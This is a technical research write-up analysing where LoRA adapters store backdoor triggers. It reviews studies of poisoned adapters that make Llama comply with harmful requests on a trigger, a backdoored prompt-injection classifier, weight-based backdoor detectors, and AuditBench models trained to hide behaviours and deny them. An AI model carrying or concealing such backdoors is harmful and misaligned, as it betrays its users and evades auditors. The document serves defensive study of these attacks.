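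With 448 vectors in each group, and assuming the vectors are independent, the difference between two shares near 22 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The control could therefore distinguish 22 per cent from a random baseline of 16 per cent or less. If A0 also scored 22 per cent, the interpretability of the trained vectors would not be evidence of learning. The categories need the same comparison, because a random A0 might be equally monosemantic but respond less often to reasoning phrases.

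Interpreting the drift, A − A0, as a third probe would also help, because A0 can largely determine which inputs activate the trained A most strongly, even when the drift points in a meaningful direction. If the seed is lost, fresh random vectors of the same length can stand in for A0, but computing the drift requires the true A0.

Neither comparison would show that the model uses what A detects. To test that, one could replace each adapter's A·x with its average over many tokens, leave B unchanged and repeat the benchmarks. If the scores stayed about the same, the 448 adapters would be acting mainly as fixed steering vectors, and features such as "Wait" would be incidental. If the scores fell, one could keep the average at its trained value and add back only the variation from A0, A0·(x − μ). If the scores then recovered, A's random starting direction would be good enough. If they didn't,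 that would be evidence that the reasoning depends on something A learned.

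## Do backdoored adapters keep their trigger in A, and what does reading only B miss?

A backdoored adapter probably doesn't have to learn its trigger in the down-projection A. Random measurements across many layers can separate inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, and adapters with A frozen at its random start produced the attacker's chosen output almost as often as adapters with a trained A. But reading only the up-projection B isn't enough to recover the trigger, because B stores it in terms of A's measurements. As before, cosines with the random start, A0, are calculated.

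### Why a trigger is a hard case

Shifting the model's activations in nearly the same way on every input is often enough for ordinary tasks and perhaps for emergent misalignment. It isn't enough for a backdoor, because the adapter has to change the model's output only when the trigger is present.

Suppose the trigger shifts a layer's input from x to x + δ. The adapter's contribution then changes by

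(alpha/r)BAδ

so the adapter in that layer can't react to a δ that is perpendicular to the row space of A.

The layer's frozen weights still pass δ on to the rest of the model, so later layers can detect the trigger themselves. The adapter can add much the same vector to every input, and later layers can combine that vector with the trigger signal. The risk task with a trigger in the previous section seems to have worked this way, since a vector added at a fixed position produced behaviour that depended on the trigger. A working backdoor therefore doesn't prove that any A matrix distinguishes triggered inputs from other inputs.

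### How random readings add up

A random A can also do the separating itself if there are enough readings. Suppose a layer's inputs vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and the trigger shifts them by a distance of 20. A row of A aimed along δ would separate the two groups by 20 standard deviations. With random rows, the best combination of r readings separates them by about

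20 × √(r/4,096)

The table shows this separation for one adapter and for 100 adapters that each have their own random A. The error rate is for a threshold halfway between the two groups.

| Rank | Separation, one adapter | Error rate | Separation, 100 adapters | Error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.3 | 44% | 3.1 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 33% | 8.8 | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 1.3 | 27% | 12.5 | under 0.001% |

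A single adapter with a random A detects the trigger poorly at any of these ranks, but a hundred together detect it well at rank 8. The model can combine them because each B can add its share of the evidence along the same output direction, so the shares sum across layers. A later nonlinear step then has to turn the sum into a decision. The assumption that every layer has an equally large shift is generous, but the example shows why a trigger is harder to detect with a random A when the rank is low.

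When A is random, the trigger ends up in B in a kind of code. At the first SGD step, B becomes a multiple of G A0ᵀ, where G is the full gradient. If the poisoned examples call for an output change u when the input contains δ, then G contains a multiple of uδᵀ, and B gains a multiple of

u(A0δ)ᵀ

The output change u can be read directly from B, but the trigger δ appears there only as A0δ, a list of r numbers that can't be interpreted without A0. Working out what the adapter responds to therefore requires A, even if training hasn't changed it.

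### Backdoors trained with A frozen

While testing a defence in *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained some backdoored adapters with A trainable and others, called LoRI-D, with A frozen at its random start. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems and poisoned 5 per cent of the examples so that a trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests. All adapters used rank 32, alpha 64 and a learning rate of 0.00005.

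The table gives the percentage of triggered harmful prompts on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns are for the same adapters with the defence switched on.

| Trigger | A trained | A frozen | A trained, defended | A frozen, defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| An odd word | 71.7 | 68.7 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| A phrase naming a topic | 77.8 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 26.3 |
| A phrase giving the year | 82.8 | 79.8 | 44.4 | 29.3 |
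| All three together | 82.8 | 80.8 | 46.4 | 30.3 |
| Any one of the three | 68.7 | 66.7 | 26.2 | 21.0 |
| Average | 76.8 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 25.4 |

Freezing A lowered the attack success rate by 3.2 points on average, and accuracy on GSM8K was slightly higher (73.1 against 72.3 per cent). The undefended rates are all multiples of 1/99, so each test probably used 99 prompts, and the gaps are two to six prompts. Chance could explain any one of them. All five are reductions, but the attacks probably shared their test prompts, so the five results aren't independent.

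The two versions were probably not near-copies. If training used all 7,473 GSM8K training problems for the stated three epochs at a batch size of 2, it ran for about 11,200 steps. Random-sign steps at a constant learning rate would have lowered the trained A's cosine with A0 to about 0.86 in layers with 4,096 inputs.

A more serious gap is that Huo and colleagues report success only on prompts that contain the trigger, so an adapter that made the model comply with harmful requests in general would score just as well. Their own measurements make this plausible. They used prompts without triggers to compute each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In the late layers, the backdoored adapters turned this direction away from the base model's much more than a clean adapter did. So the backdoored adapters had changed how the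 model represents harmful requests even when no trigger was present. The results show that a random A is enough for a high success rate on triggered prompts, but not that it is enough for a backdoor that activates only on the trigger.

The defence adds vectors to the activations of the last eight layers to restore the base model's refusal direction, without reading the adapter's weights. It worked better on the frozen-A adapters, and most of the difference came from three of the five triggers. This may be because training A makes a backdoor harder to suppress, because frozen-A adapters change the model less, or because the defence's fixed strength happened to suit them.

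### Does low rank protect against backdoors?

If A stayed random, a backdoor should become more reliable as the rank rises, because each layer gets more random projections of its input. Rank should matter less if A learned the trigger quickly, since one row aligned with the trigger would be enough.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested adapters of three ranks on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The adapters classified prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts meant to override a model's instructions. The trigger, a citation of an internet standard, made the backdoored adapters classify an injection as harmless. Each training run lasted 200 steps and used 546 clean examples, plus 25 poisoned ones for the backdoored adapters.

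| Rank | Adapters | Attack success | Accuracy on clean prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 3 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 3 | 100% | 95.4% |

The rank-16 figure comes from one seed, but three other rank-16 adapters with 24 poisoned examples averaged 93.9 per cent, so the difference from rank 8 is probably real. The learning rate is unlikely to explain it, because with alpha fixed at 16 the first updates to a layer are about equally large at every rank. The pattern fits a mostly random A, but it also fits a shortage of capacity in B, which has half as many columns at rank 8 as at rank 16. Repeating the comparison with A frozen would help separate these explanations. If training had encoded the trigger in A, the rank-8 adapter with a trained A should do much better than the one with a frozen A.

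Liang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by theory. Their work on the neural tangent kernel came up earlier as an argument for a constant A, but its main purpose was to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning under attacks on the training data. In the adapted layer, full fine-tuning compares two inputs x and x′ through xᵀx′, while LoRA compares them through xᵀAᵀAx′. The difference depends on the matrix

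AᵀA − I

For a layer with n inputs and the default start, this matrix has n − r eigenvalues equal to −1 and r eigenvalues near −2/3. The printed theorem lists the eigenvalues of AᵀA instead, but its conclusion that none is positive still holds. As a result, LoRA has fewer of what the paper calls information bits and responds more smoothly to the training data. Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which corrupts training data to lower overall accuracy. They report that their experiments support both conclusions.

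An eigenvalue of −1 means the adapter doesn't respond to that input direction at all. On average, a random A of rank 16 passes on only 0.13 per cent of the squared length of δ in a layer with 4,096 inputs. But it shrinks all other differences between inputs by the same average factor, and a higher learning rate can make up for that. The handicap that remains is the loss of separation shown in the earlier table. The theory understates how much of that loss many layers can repair, because it assumes that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in only one layer. It also treats A as constant, so it can't describe a run in which a row of A turns towards the trigger. A backdoor may need more poisoned data at low rank, but the success rates above show that low rank doesn't prevent one.

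### What separates poisoned adapters from clean ones

Researchers have also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, which could show whether training on a trigger detectably changes A. Lelle computed 19 summary features from the adapters on all 196 matrices of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, seven in each of 28 layers. Most described the size of BA or the distribution of its singular values. One group of features used the logarithm of B's length divided by A's length.

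The main test compared 4 clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones at rank 16. Lelle then repeated it on two other models. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50.

| Feature | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How much the size of BA varies between matrices | 100 | 64.5 | 55.6 |
| Average size of BA, feed-forward matrices | 99.2 | 69.7 | 100 |
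| Average size of BA, all matrices | 98.3 | 68.4 | 100 |
| Average ratio of B's length to A's | 86.7 | 65.8 | 100 |
| Evenness of the singular values | 80.8 | 65.8 | 77.8 |

On Qwen 1.5B, other measures of whether a few singular directions dominate BA scored only 52 to 64. Lelle takes this as evidence that a backdoor does not occupy a few strong directions within a matrix.

The ratio of B's length to A's was higher in poisoned adapters, but it gives very little information about A. In the attention layers, random-sign steps would have lengthened A by less than 1 per cent over these 200 steps, so the ratio mostly depends on the length of B. The size of BA also gives little information about A, because BA is about 0.58 times as long as B when A is close to random. A detector that used only B would have produced nearly the same scores.

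Lelle chose the best features and set the thresholds on the same adapters that the scores describe, with no separate test set. Chance alone would rarely produce a perfect ordering of 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters, but with 3 of each, a single feature has a 1 in 10 chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other, and Lelle tried 19 features. Lelle calls the small number of clean adapters a limitation. Lelle also found that thresholds didn't carry over between ranks, as the rank-16 threshold flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

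On Qwen 7B, adapters with different seeds differed more than clean and poisoned adapters with the same seed. Lelle attributes this to initialisation, but the seed also set the order of the training examples and the choice of examples to poison. Random differences in the size of A0 are far too small to explain the seed effect directly. The starting directions and the data order might each have affected what B learned.

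Even where the best feature worked, it may not have detected the backdoor itself. On Qwen 1.5B, adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had attack success rates of 0, 0 and 1.7 per cent, no higher than a clean adapter's, but all three scored above the clean range on the best feature. The feature therefore seems to respond to poisoned training examples even when they don't produce a working backdoor. Examples whose labels contradict the rest of the data may require larger updates. Training clean adapters with a few harmless but mislabelled examples would test this explanation.

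### A larger test with a held-out set

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used many more adapters than Lelle. Their paper, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, appears in the first section under its earlier title, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they calibrated a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. The trigger was either a rare string or a short introductory phrase, and 1, 3 or 5 per cent of each poisoned adapter's training data was poisoned.

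The detector uses the rank-16 updates to the four attention matrices of the 21st layer. For each update, it computes the largest singular value, that value's share of the total, the Frobenius norm, the entropy of the singular values and the kurtosis of BA's entries. A logistic regression combines the resulting 20 numbers. It made no errors on any of the three models.

The held-out adapters came from new training runs, but their four clean tasks, two kinds of trigger and range of poisoning rates had all appeared in calibration. The result shows that the detector generalises to new training runs, but not that it generalises to unfamiliar attacks. Although none of the 50 clean adapters raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate for one model could still be as high as 6 per cent, which would be a problem on a site with hundreds of thousands of adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues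 report no attack success rates, so some of the adapters they detected may have had no working backdoor. They also caution that each model family needs its own calibration and that they assumed an attacker who wasn't trying to evade the detector.

Their most useful features were nearly the opposite of Lelle's. Individually, and averaged over the four matrices, the two size measures scored only 57 to 65, while the measures of concentration and kurtosis scored 75 to 98. The choice of clean adapters may explain much of this. Lelle's adapters all learned one task, so a difference of 1 to 3 per cent in update size was visible. Here the clean adapters came from eight tasks, whose updates would vary widely in size and hide such a difference.

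Kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme entries stand out, was the best single feature on Llama, at 97.9. It could reflect learning in A, because BA has extreme entries if A weights a few input features much more than the rest. But BA also has extreme entries if B changes a few outputs much more than the rest, even with a random A. Computing kurtosis for A and B separately would show which matrix the signal came from.

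### How far A may have moved

None of the three papers on detection and defence compares the trained A in a backdoored adapter with its random start, A0. Lelle's published sizes for BA allow a rough estimate of how far A moved, because they imply how far B's entries moved from zero. Under Adam, the entries of A and B take steps of about the same size. If A's entries also moved about as far as B's overall, the clean adapters on Qwen 1.5B would have ended as follows.

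| Adapted matrix | Inputs | Typical starting entry of A | Estimated movement | Cosine with A0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention, query | 1,536 | 0.0147 | 0.0027 | 0.98 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 1,536 | 0.0147 | 0.0046 | 0.95 |
| Feed-forward, last | 8,960 | 0.0061 | 0.0051 | 0.76 |

Poisoning increased the size of BA in these matrices by only 1 to 3 per cent, so the cosines would be nearly the same in a backdoored adapter. A whole-matrix comparison with A0 would hardly show what the trigger added to A. Detecting it would require looking at the direction of the drift, ideally by comparing clean and poisoned adapters that started from the same seed.

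The last feed-forward matrix is the best place to look for the backdoor. Lelle ran a poisoned model on 30 triggered prompts, replacing the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers at a time with those from a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the attack succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut this to 3.3 per cent, and replacing those of the gate matrix in layers 17 to 20 cut it to 10 per cent. Replacing those of the attention value matrices never brought it below 46.7 per cent.

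So the backdoor depended most on the type of matrix in which A probably moved furthest. This may be a coincidence, since the experiment compared one poisoned adapter with one clean one. It also replaced whole outputs, which combine the effects of A, B and all the earlier layers. Restoring A0 in these matrices while keeping the trained B would test A's role more directly.

### What reading only B misses

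B determines which changes an adapter can make to a layer's output but not which inputs cause them, so two adapters with the same B can respond to different inputs.

In their detection study, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested backdoors that made the model print variants of "HACKED". For one attention matrix in Llama, they took the strongest singular direction of BA and listed the 20 words it promoted most. No variant appeared in the lists for clean adapters. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the first variant ranked about fifth on average. With 3 per cent it ranked about tenth, and with 1 per cent it was usually missing. An auditor could have learned from this output-side evidence what a strongly poisoned adapter would print, but not which input string would trigger the backdoor.

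B can also mislead about which output changes matter. If the layer's inputs have covariance Σ, the adapter's outputs have a covariance proportional to

B(AΣAᵀ)Bᵀ

Reading B alone amounts to replacing the middle part of the formula with the identity matrix. That is reasonable if A is random and the inputs vary equally in all directions, but real inputs don't. A large column of B may do little because few inputs activate the matching row of A. If the auditor estimates Σ from ordinary text, even the full formula will understate a backdoor, because the text doesn't contain the trigger.

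Reading the full product BA restores the input directions, but it may still recover the trigger direction δ poorly. By the earlier calculation for rank 16, the direction recovered with a random A would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with δ. The cosine could be much higher if training had turned A towards the trigger. Either way, δ is a direction in the model's activations, so the auditor would have to run the model on candidate texts to find a phrase that produces it.

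Some auditing methods use BA and then question the model about its own behaviour. One of them keeps only the strongest singular component of each weight change before questioning the resulting model. It was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained with LoRA to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. An investigating model read the answers to 15 questions and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It found the behaviour in 85 to 98 per cent of cases when the models had learned it from documents describing it, but in only 18 to 38 per cent when they had learned it from example conversations.

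Training on the documents may have made it easier for a model to describe its behaviour. Before they were trained to deny their behaviour, the document-trained models admitted to it 59 per cent of the time, against 10.5 per cent for the others. The document-trained models' weight changes also tended to be closer to rank 1, so truncating them lost less. In a different model, trained to exploit 52 biases, keeping only the strongest component revealed none of them, and keeping two or three components revealed three of the biases.

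Behaviours that appear only in certain contexts were among the hardest to find on AuditBench, which suggests that backdoors are likely to be hard to find too. This method reads the strongest component's output direction but not its input direction. It relies on the questions to bring the behaviour out, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a question.
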